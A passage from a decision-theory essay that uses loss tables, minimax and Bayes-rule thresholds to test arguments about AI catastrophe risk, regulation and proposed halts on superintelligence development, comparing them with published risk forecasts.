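A minimax rule can be inadmissible in a finite table too. In the version of the release table that adds 60 to both losses if the system is dangerous, withholding has a loss of 40 if the system is safe and 60 if it is dangerous. Withholding the system and also deleting the research behind it might have losses of 50 and 60. Deleting the research as well is then minimax, because its worst case is the same, but withholding alone dominates it. It is still a Bayes rule for p = 1. Reporting three or more readings, however, isn't a Bayes rule for any prior, so a planner who does it implies no odds and also chooses a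 dominated rule.

The number of means matters because a very wide prior puts little weight near any one point. Suppose a rival rule is never worse than reporting a single reading and is better over a unit interval near zero. Under the normal prior with τ = 100, no rule can lower the average risk by more than 0.0001, and the interval has a weight of about 0.004. The rival's average advantage on the interval is therefore at most 0.025. This bound falls to 0.00025 at τ = 10,000 and approaches zero as τ grows, so the rival can have no advantage there.

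With three means, the possible saving at τ = 100 is 0.0003, but a unit cube near zero has a weight of only 0.00000006. The limit on the rival's advantage is therefore in the thousands, too high to rule anything out. Duanmu and Roy also apply a version of this argument to two means, but there the saving and the weight shrink at the same rate as τ grows, so the limit stays near 12.6. Reporting two readings is still admissible, but the proof needs priors of a different shape.

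### An infinite loss

The implied probability of danger falls as the loss from releasing a dangerous system grows. Some people would say that a catastrophe such as human extinction is infinitely bad, which takes this to its limit:

| | Controllable | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 0 | ∞ |
| **Withhold** | 40 | 0 |

Releasing now has an infinite expected loss for every p above zero, even one in a trillion, while withholding has an expected loss of 40(1 − p), so withholding is the Bayes rule for every positive p. Releasing is better only at p = 0, if we count zero times infinity as zero. A developer's choice to withhold therefore shows only that their p is not zero.

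The minimax value is 40, since withholding is the only rule whose worst-case loss is finite. There is no least favorable prior, because no value of p makes the smallest expected loss equal to 40. That loss is 39.6 at p = 0.01 and 39.996 at p = 0.0001, and it approaches 40 as p shrinks toward 0, but at p = 0 it drops to 0.

An infinite loss also makes imperfect evidence useless to a minimax developer. If releasing a dangerous system counts as an infinite loss, and a safety test misses one dangerous system in a billion, then releasing systems that pass the test still has infinite risk. The developer therefore withholds the system whatever the test shows.

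An infinite loss causes a stranger problem if withholding isn't perfectly safe. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of stealing a withheld system, and a stolen dangerous system does as much harm as a released one. One percent of infinity is still infinity, so both actions have infinite risk if the system is dangerous. If it is controllable, releasing has a risk of 0 and withholding has a risk of at least 39.6, even if a theft would bring the full benefits. Releasing therefore dominates withholding. People choose an infinite loss to express extreme caution, but here it favors the reckless action. If the loss were a million instead, withholding would reduce the expected loss in the dangerous state from 1,000,000 to 10,000, and it would be the better choice for any p above about 0.00004.

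The same problem can arise when every loss is finite but the losses have no upper limit. Suppose a dangerous system can have severity 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the loss from releasing it is 200, 400, 800, doubling each time. If each severity is half as likely as the one before, each adds 100p to the expected loss of releasing. There are infinitely many severities, so the total is infinite for every positive p. If the probabilities fall a little faster, the total is finite. The case for withholding can then depend on how quickly the probabilities fall at severities nobody has observed.

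Polson and Zantedeschi state their version of the complete class theorem only for rules with finite risks. Infinite losses cause less trouble when some rule avoids them in every state. In their forecasting example, the forecaster can keep the forecast away from 0 and 1 by adding half a success to the count and one to the number of trials. This rule has finite risk at every rate strictly between 0 and 1, so it dominates forecasting by the raw frequency.

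### Giving up countable additivity

In ordinary probability theory, probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting account of probability, required this only for finitely many events, as does Savage's theory. A probability that is only *finitely additive* allows a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but one of them is certain to win.

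Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, use a finitely additive prior for the normal mean θ. The prior stays the same when the whole line shifts left or right, so it gives every bounded interval probability zero. After a reading X, the posterior distribution of θ is normal and centered at X. Estimating θ by X is a Bayes rule under this prior and has an average risk of 1, so the prior is least favorable.

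Their main theorem uses a weaker standard than admissibility. A rule is *extended admissible* if no other rule improves on it by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. When the loss is bounded and the available rules form a convex set, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for finitely additive priors. The proof again separates two convex sets, but in a space with infinitely many coordinates, one for each state.

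Although squared error is unbounded, Heath and Sudderth show separately that reporting the readings is a Bayes rule for any number of means. With three or more means, the James–Stein rule dominates it, though by a margin that approaches zero. A rule can therefore be Bayes for a prior of this kind and still be dominated.

Whether such a prior can be read as odds depends on when the odds are posted. Heath and Sudderth imagine a master of ceremonies who picks a state and draws data from it. A bookie sees the data and posts odds on the state, and a gambler then places bets. The bookie's odds are *coherent* if no finite set of bets gives the gambler an expected profit above some fixed positive amount in every state. They prove that odds are coherent exactly when they come from a finitely additive prior.

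After a reading of 3, for example, the bookie can safely offer even odds that θ is above 3, and put the probability that it is between 2 and 4 at about 68%. Equal weights on the whole line, which are an improper prior, give the same odds, but some other improper priors give incoherent odds. Heath and Sudderth (1989), in *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors*, give conditions under which an improper prior gives coherent odds.

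The prior is much less informative before the reading. Heath and Sudderth note that there are often many priors unaffected by shifts, and that any of them can be used. One gives the positive numbers a probability of 1/2 and another gives them 9/10. Reporting the reading is a Bayes rule for both, so you can't tell which prior someone holds by seeing them report it.

A Bayesian with a finitely additive prior can also be indifferent between two actions when one is better in every state. In the lottery over whole numbers, suppose one action has a loss of 1/n when number n wins and another has no loss. The second is better in every state. But the winning number is certain to be larger than any number one can name, so the first action's expected loss is below every positive amount and must be zero, the same as the second's. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, describes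 two known classes of paradox that come from giving up countable additivity, this kind of indifference and money pumps. He proposes to resolve both by treating finitely additive probabilities as traces of countably additive ones.

The most general theorem of this type allows infinite losses. In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) assume only that the loss is bounded below. They prove that every such problem has a minimal complete class made up of Bayes rules. Each problem also has a minimax rule and a least favorable prior, and every minimax rule is a Bayes rule for that prior.

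Their theorem requires finitely additive chance devices as well as priors. In their example, a forecaster is penalized for being on the wrong side of 1/2 and may want to name a probability as close to 1/2 as possible but still above it, so no ordinary forecast is best. A finitely additive device solves this by picking a number above 1/2 that is certain to be within any positive distance of 1/2 that one names, though no real coin or computer can do this.

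The theorem applies even to the release table with an infinite loss, where no ordinary prior is least favorable. The prior it supplies is the limit of ordinary priors as p, the probability of danger, shrinks to zero. This limit is more than a list of probabilities, so it can give danger a probability of zero and still make the expected loss of releasing infinite. The zero probability alone would suggest that the developer saw no danger, which would not explain well why it withheld release.

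### Infinitesimal probabilities

Another repair enlarges the number system. *Nonstandard analysis*, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, adds infinitely large numbers and infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. The usual rules of arithmetic apply to all of them. In this system, a list can include every ordinary state and still behave like a finite list. Duanmu and Roy use such a list to extend the proof for finitely many states, including its separating line, to infinitely many states.

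In a number system that includes infinite and infinitesimal numbers, a rule with finite risks is extended admissible exactly when, for some prior, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the smallest possible. For the normal mean, the prior can be a normal distribution with an infinitely large variance K². The average risk of reporting the reading is then above the smallest possible by 1/(K² + 1), which is infinitesimal. For the developer who always estimates a failure rate of zero, the prior puts all its weight on one infinitesimal rate.

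*Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) covers any problem with randomized rules, finite risks and a lower limit on the loss. It proves that a rule is admissible exactly when it is the best of the ordinary rules under a prior that gives every state positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) similarly proves a minimax theorem for arbitrary decision problems.

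The careless release is inadmissible, but it ties with the ordinary full release at p = 0. The positive weights exclude rules like this because even an infinitesimal p breaks the tie.

Duanmu and Roy say that their approach gives the statistician "a much richer collection of real numbers to express their beliefs", but it is hard to see what belief an infinitesimal probability would express. One alarm from the original safety test multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5. Ten independent alarms would multiply them by about 3.4 million, but infinitesimal odds would still be infinitesimal. With ordinary losses, a developer who gives danger an infinitesimal prior probability would release the system after any number of alarms, because that probability can affect the choice only when the expected losses are otherwise equal.

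If the loss from a catastrophe were an infinitely large number D instead of ∞, the release table would again have a least favorable prior, p = 40/(40 + D). The problem with the thieves would also go away, because 1% of D is less than D. But withholding would imply only that the odds of danger were at least 40 to D, and no one knows how to choose between D and, say, twice D.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

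All these repairs start from a given set of states, even if the set is infinite. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that no one can supply this set for the most advanced AI systems. They compare AI with medicine. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so the main question is how often it will happen. But some possible harms of advanced AI have never happened, and nobody has thought of them. Past experience is a poor guide, because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

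Carpenter and colleagues conclude that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes are indeterminate. They link the problem to countable additivity, but note that de Finetti would object. Giving up countable additivity doesn't solve the problem, because a finitely additive prior also needs a set of states. Minimax has the same problem, because a developer can't find the worst case in a state that the table leaves out.

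An obvious reply is to add a state called "something else", so that the list is complete by definition. The trouble is that the theorem also needs the loss from each action in that state. The developer would have to make the numbers up, and they can decide the result:

| Loss from releasing in "something else" | Loss from withholding in "something else" | Action with the smaller worst case |
|---|---|---|
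| 50 | 20 | Withhold (40, compared with 100) |
| 500 | 100 | Withhold (100, compared with 500) |
| 500 | 1,000 | Release (500, compared with 1,000) |

The last row might describe a disaster that the system would have helped to prevent. A Bayesian has a similar problem. With a probability of 0.1 for "dangerous" and 0.05 for "something else", withholding is better only if the loss from releasing is at least 480 greater than the loss from withholding in the unlisted state. The developer would also need to know how often a safety test raises an alarm in that state, and nobody can measure this for a danger that nobody has thought of.

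The developer could try stating only limits instead of inventing exact numbers. Suppose each action's loss under "something else" could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. Both losses might then be 1,000, so every rule has the same worst-case loss, 1,000, and all of them are minimax. Under regret, the loss from releasing could be 1,000 more or 1,000 less than the loss from withholding, so the minimax rule is to toss a fair coin. A catch-all with limits this wide completes the list but makes the original columns irrelevant to the choice.

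A catch-all works when the unlisted possibilities have roughly the same losses as a listed state, because the table distinguishes states only by their losses. If every unimagined danger would cause a loss of about 100 when the developer releases the system and no loss when the developer withholds it, all of them belong in the "dangerous" column, and the break-even probability of 2/7 applies to them together. So the developer doesn't have to foresee every kind of accident or attack, although Carpenter and colleagues sometimes seem to suggest otherwise. Their argument is stronger for losses. They write that specifying how large the losses might be "requires knowing something about what could go wrong". A developer who has no idea what an unlisted harm would be can hardly know that withholding the system prevents it.

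Carpenter and colleagues propose to reduce the number of unimagined harms by writing detailed scenarios. They model this on an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive cesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one group would write the scenarios and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would repeat this many times. In the release table, each new scenario could have its own column and losses, and take some of its probability from "something else".

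This should improve the loss table, but it can't show how much probability remains in the catch-all. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty subway cars on five New York lines. That exact sequence is very unlikely, even if an attack of the same general kind is not. Adding up the underwriters' estimates for separate scenarios therefore gives at best a lower limit on the probability of harm, and a developer who used the total as p would leave out every harm nobody had listed.

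## Testing worst-case arguments about AI risk

People who argue about the worst that AI could do rarely write down a loss table. Writing one shows what probabilities their conclusions require. Nobody appears to have done this for AI policy using Wald's theorem by name. The nearest attempt, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), uses decision theory to examine whether machines will outperform people at making choices with missing data. It cites Wald but sets his theory aside, and it is not about how to regulate AI. Epanomeritakis and Viviano use Wald's theorems to prove that their policy problem has a minimax strategy and a least favorable prior, but they apply the result to cash transfers.

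### The case against using probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways, none of which works for extinction by AI. Insurers use past cases, but extinction by AI has no precedent. Astronomers have a theory that lets them estimate the rate of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and governance. The third way is personal judgment, which they say produces "feelings dressed up as numbers".

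Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record can't earn a forecaster trust on rare events: the forecaster could exaggerate every tiny risk without anyone finding out. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the first one score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic score and about a trillion under a squared-error score.

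Their objection is limited to public policy. They don't mind companies using such forecasts, but they think a government needs reasons it can explain before it restricts anyone's freedom. They therefore reject limits on AI development and favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Their book *AI Snake Oil* goes further. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which criticizes calls to wait for more evidence, quotes the book as saying that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful". (AGI is AI that can match people at most tasks.)

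### Tokson's reply

The law professor Matthew Tokson takes the opposite view of regulation. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) points out that governments already act on risks they can't measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. He calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that suits a maximin strategy (minimax stated in gains instead of losses). He considers SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. The California bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

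The options are then to pass no new rules, to adopt basic requirements, or to wait until someone has a reliable probability. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no such probability is coming, waiting for one has the same losses as passing no rules, plus the cost of the research. It is therefore dominated. (Waiting for other news, such as signs of dangerous abilities in new models, is a different option.)

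Tokson says only that regulation would reduce the risk, so the table needs a state in which catastrophe happens despite the rules. He gives no losses. The figures below are assumptions, with a catastrophe set at 1,000 and the requirements costing between 1 and 10:

| | Controllable | Catastrophe the rules would prevent | Catastrophe the rules would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No new rules** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
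| **Basic requirements** | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 1,001 to 1,010 |

The requirements add the same loss in all three states and prevent a loss of 1,000 in one of them, a preventable catastrophe. If they add a loss of 1, they minimize expected loss if and only if the probability of that state is at least 0.1%. If they add a loss of 10, the threshold is 1%. It doesn't matter how the remaining probability is divided between the other two states.

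Under maximin, however, the best choice is to pass no rules. The worst-case loss is 1,000 without rules and slightly more with them, because the public pays for the requirements and suffers the catastrophe anyway. This is the problem of the unavoidable harm again, and Tokson surely wouldn't accept the result.

There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to minimize the largest regret, which is between 990 and 999 for passing no rules and between 1 and 10 for adopting the requirements. Randomizing makes almost no difference, since the minimax-regret rule adopts the requirements with probability at least 99%.

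The other repair is to merge the two catastrophic states and give the requirements a known chance of preventing disaster. If that chance is 25%, their worst-case risk falls to between 751 and 760, and they become the maximin choice. They are then better only if the overall probability of catastrophe is at least 0.4% to 4%. But nobody has measured that chance of success, so this repair depends on a number about as hard to defend as p.

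Doubling the loss from a catastrophe halves the threshold. An infinite loss would make the two options impossible to compare, since both would have an infinite expected loss whenever the unpreventable catastrophe had any probability. The table also leaves out the state in which the rules themselves cause a catastrophe. That seems far-fetched for basic safety requirements, but much less so for stronger measures.

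Tokson combines maximin with two conditions that depend on probabilities, which maximin ignores. He limits it to "nontrivial" risks, and he accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it prevented probably outweighed the harms. He also explains how to estimate the probability of extinction from AI, by multiplying the chances that someone builds a vastly capable AI, that it is misaligned with human goals, and that it then causes extinction. If those chances were 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10, each conditional on the earlier ones, the probability would be 1%.

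Narayanan and Kapoor would call all three numbers guesses, but for this choice the estimate only has to be on the correct side of the threshold.

### When maximin is a poor guide

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, agrees with Tokson that regulators sometimes face risks to which they can't assign probabilities, possibly including those from AI. But in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he warns against maximin when avoiding the worst case would be very costly, would give up large benefits, or would create uncertain risks of its own. Sunstein says little more about the third condition, although it may matter most for AI.

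One of Sunstein's examples is a new technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, because a ban guarantees zero. By the break-even formula, the ban is better only if the probability of the loss is at least 2,000/2,010, or 99.5%. A regulator with no idea of the probability can still see that this threshold is very high.

Sunstein builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and can't accept the worst outcome. The last two conditions mean that the loss from needless caution is small compared with the loss from catastrophe. The break-even probability is then very low, so nearly every prior also recommends caution, and maximin is least needed in the cases where it is most plausible. Sunstein considers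 a similar objection, that the rule is trivial if people can avoid catastrophe while sacrificing almost nothing, and replies that real precautions rarely involve so little sacrifice. For instance, eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and wealth.

Maximin also sets no limit on how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with others that are merely very bad but up to 90% likely. If it spends everything on preventing even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that will probably happen.

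Sunstein makes the fair point that choices can reveal probabilities even when the chooser faces real uncertainty. His dogs, for example, may face real uncertainty even though their reactions to cars and mysterious noises reveal probabilities. But a break-even probability comes from the losses, not from anyone's beliefs. Sunstein himself recommends break-even analysis when the uncertainty has limits. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall.

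### A call for a halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They write, "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They admit that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry money and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think a race would be more dangerous.

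The options are to continue, to halt everywhere, or to pause only in the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-only pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If those months achieved nothing, the pause would have the same losses as continuing plus the losses from pausing itself, so continuing would dominate it.

Pausing is undominated under some assumptions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, model two rival states and find that if losing control is bad enough, it can be rational for one to pause even while the other races. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. In a simplified version of their problem, a state that races wins unless it loses control, and a state that pauses gains nothing. Racing is then a bad bet if losing control is more than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as bad as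 winning is good.

For the worldwide halt, assume again that extinction has a loss of 1,000, and that halting has a loss between 20 and 200. The loss from halting is the same in both states, because people would live without superintelligence whether or not it would have been controllable. Continuing has a loss of 0 if superintelligence would be controllable and 1,000 if it would be dangerous. Halting is therefore better only if p is at least 2% when its loss is 20, or at least 20% when its loss is 200. Halting is also the minimax choice, even when lotteries are available.

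At p = 10%, halting is better only if the loss from halting is no more than 100. So when Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance unacceptable, they imply that extinction would be at least ten times as bad as the halt. Many people will readily agree, but not everyone does.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a very different threshold by counting years of life. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 by curing aging. Launching it immediately then gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. On the scale used here, a permanent halt would have a loss of 971 out of 1,000. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

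This simple model ignores future generations. Counting them would make extinction a greater loss and lower the threshold. Bostrom also finds that waiting a few years for safety research is often better than launching immediately. Still, the gap between thresholds of 10% and 97% comes entirely from the losses, not from how dangerous AI is.

### A halt that backfires

The table so far assumes that everyone obeys the halt. Suppose instead that today's leading developers would keep control of superintelligence if they continued, but that under a halt a less careful developer builds it in secret and loses control. The halt then causes the catastrophe:

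| | Controllable | Dangerous, and the halt works | The halt backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| **Halt everywhere** | 20 to 200 | 20 to 200 | 1,020 to 1,200 |

Even some supporters of a halt take this possibility seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord favors a moratorium but told Robert Wiblin in an interview that it could let computing power accumulate, or leave many developers just below the limit and ready to race once it ends. Bostrom likewise warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues try to make the last column improbable by tracking AI chips, inspecting data centers and putting pressure on countries that refuse to join. They acknowledge that better algorithms could weaken the agreement by producing more capable systems from the same number of operations.

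Let b be the probability that AI is dangerous and the halt works, and c the probability that the halt backfires. If the halt costs h, it is the better option only if

b ≥ c + h/1,000.

Each percentage point of c therefore raises the threshold by one point. If h is 100, the threshold is 10% when a halt can't backfire, 15% when c is 5%, and 30% when c is 20%.

A planner who uses minimax without randomizing now has to switch from halting to continuing, however improbable the new column is, because the worst-case loss is 1,000 for continuing and 1,020 to 1,200 for halting. The result is also fragile, because the planner would have to switch back if a halt delayed the catastrophe by many years and that delay reduced the loss by more than the halt added.

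Allowing lotteries doesn't help much. The minimax rule is then to toss a fair coin between continuing and halting, which gives a worst-case risk of 510 to 600. Under minimax regret, the probability of halting is between 40% and 49%. It is hard to imagine a government choosing its AI policy this way, or two governments sticking to the result. The analysis could also include a state in which superintelligence is dangerous and the halt fails to prevent it. Adding this state wouldn't change the formula for b, but it would rule out the coin toss under plain loss, because any chance of halting would raise the worst case above 1,000.

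*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) calls maximin "a blunt tool" when precaution is expensive, and describes alternative rules that take a weighted average of an option's worst and best outcomes. In this table, the worst and best outcomes of halting are each worse than those of continuing by exactly h, so these rules favor continuing whatever the weights. Like maximin, they ignore how probable the columns are, but the choice here depends on those probabilities.

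### Refusing to regulate

The same formula applies to people who would do nothing, because continuing is the better option only if b is at most c + h/1,000. If the halt causes a loss of 100 and can't backfire, b must be at most 10%. Someone who opposes a halt because the probability is unknowable has still made a choice that is best only if that probability is low enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", which would raise the limit because it means that c is greater than b in the table. A commenter on their essay replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The commenter seems to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to argue the point elsewhere, but without that argument, their case against a halt has to depend on a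 low b or a high h.

They could also defend it on grounds of legitimacy. If a government must not restrict people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject, a halt isn't among its options, so we can't infer from its decision to continue how it would compare halting with continuing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be good political philosophy, but the loss table has no default row.

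Their positive proposal holds up better. Suppose a policy would bring a net gain of 5 if AI is controllable and would reduce the loss from 1,000 to 990 if it is dangerous. The policy then dominates doing nothing, so we can reject doing nothing without assigning a probability to danger. But the policy barely affects the case for a halt. If a halt brings a loss of 100 and can't backfire, the probability of danger needed to justify it rises only from 10% to about 10.6%.

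### Options in between

Most current proposals fall between a halt and business as usual. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Senator Adam Schiff also wants action soon, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) he calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

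In decision theory terms, monitoring gives the government an observation, and the power to block models lets it act on that observation. Suppose an official tests each advanced model before release, and blocking a model results in a loss of 100 but prevents any catastrophe it would cause. If the test has the same error rates as the original safety test and the official blocks every model that fails, the average loss is 20 for controllable models and 190 for dangerous ones.

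*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate later. We assume that building this ability costs 5 and that, if AI is dangerous, the government has some chance of noticing in time to call a halt, which costs another 100.

| Policy | Loss if controllable | Loss if dangerous | Better than both continuing and halting when p is |
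|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, with a test that catches 90% of dangerous models | 20 | 190 | 2.4% to 47% |
| Approval, with a test that catches 50% | 20 | 550 | 4.3% to 15% |
| Capacity to halt later, in time in 60% of dangerous cases | 5 | 465 | 0.9% to 21% |
| Capacity to halt later, in time in 5% | 5 | 960 | never |

The last row is another compromise that no prior supports. The other rows have wide ranges, so a senator who votes for a power to block models could think the chance of catastrophe is 3% or 40%. The range depends heavily on the quality of the evaluation, and nobody can directly measure how often a test catches a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

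Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, finds the same pattern with a model that compares the expected loss from wrongly stopping a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. Stopping is best when the ratio of the first to the second is low, allowing is best when it is high, and waiting and monitoring is best in between. These cutoffs, too, depend on both the probabilities and the losses.

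### Comparing the thresholds with forecasts

Published forecasts differ so much that they fall on both sides of most of these thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor report a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among expert forecasters and 3% among AI experts. Roussel and colleagues put typical median forecasts of extinction at around 5%, and use 15% for a wider class of catastrophes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which gives a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI if development continues at full speed. Bostrom writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom.

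The table below shows what each numerical forecast would justify if a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000:

| Forecast | Probability | Share of catastrophes that basic requirements must prevent, if they cost 1 or 10 | Highest cost at which a halt is better than continuing, if it can't backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert forecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 26%, or impossible | 3.8 |
| AI experts, extinction | 3% | 3.3% or 33% | 30 |
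| Roussel and colleagues, extinction | 5% | 2% or 20% | 50 |
| Roussel and colleagues, catastrophe | 15% | 0.7% or 6.7% | 150 |
| AI Futures Project, loss of control | 75% | 0.13% or 1.3% | 750 |

Safety requirements that sacrifice little and prevent at least a quarter of catastrophes are worth having on nearly all of these forecasts, so people whose estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 200 could still agree on them. But if a halt means a loss of 20 to 200, as assumed here, the lowest forecast in the table rules it out, while the highest supports it provided that it can't backfire. With Bostrom's life-years, a permanent halt means a loss of 971, and even a 75% risk would not be enough to justify it.

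These comparisons are only rough because extinction by 2100 is a different event from losing control during the 18 months in the AI Futures Project's example. Forecasters may also already assume that governments will respond, whereas the p in a loss table is the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing new. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates this with an asteroid. If we were nearly certain of deflecting it, we would give extinction a probability close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection.

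More evidence may not bring the forecasts together either. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if an optimistic and a pessimistic theory of AI both predict everything we have seen so far, Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them unchanged. The data then support a range of probabilities rather than a single number. A commenter objects that ordinary knowledge of algorithms and economics is already strong evidence about which theory is better. Even if the post is right, a range is enough to settle the choice when it lies entirely above or entirely below the threshold. If the threshold is inside the range, as it is for a halt, either choice has a rationalizing prior that is also a serious forecast.

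A precise estimate of the risk matters less when the precaution sacrifices little. Gan models a company that does safety research first and then resumes development. At the lowest research productivity for which this policy meets its guarantees on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't put the two losses on one scale, but the policy is worthwhile if a catastrophe is at least 0.13/0.67, or about a fifth, as bad as losing all five years of services. If the risk at full speed were only 1%, and the policy reduced the underlying monthly danger by the same factor, a catastrophe would have to be about 14 times as bad as losing those services, which extinction surely is.

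Gan's promises are worst-case guarantees, since they must hold for every level of research productivity that the regulator can't rule out. If safety research might achieve nothing, no policy can satisfy both promises, so the regulator has to rule out some possibilities before a worst-case guarantee is possible.

### How to word the conclusion

For the call for a halt, the justified conclusion is that if extinction is ten times as bad as a halt, and the halt can't backfire, then halting is better than continuing only if the chance that it would prevent a catastrophe is at least 10%. The conclusion should state the losses, because using Bostrom's would raise the threshold from 10% to 97%. It should also state the alternatives being compared, because a good approval system could be better than halting at any probability up to 47%.

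The theorem does not support the claim that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. A government's decision to halt is no more evidence about AI than a decision to continue. The theorem also does not imply that everyone who favors a halt believes the chance is that high.

It is also a mistake to argue that decisions must be based on the worst case because the probability is unknown, since the theorem doesn't favor minimax over any other way of choosing among admissible rules. The opposite argument, that governments should do nothing because the probability is unknown, fails for the same reason.

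Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a related argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They note that experts generally agree the risk isn't zero, and conclude from the size of the possible harm that international law obliges states to reduce it. They may be right about the law, but when losses are finite, knowing that the probability is above zero justifies only precautions with no downside. Any other precaution needs a probability above some positive threshold, and an advocate who won't state that threshold omits the part of the argument that opponents could check.

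Finally, the number x in "only if p is at least x" may not exist. In finite tables like these, it exists whenever some prior supports the option. With infinitely many states, the theorem as Polson and Zantedeschi state it also allows limits of Bayes rules, and these may not imply any odds.
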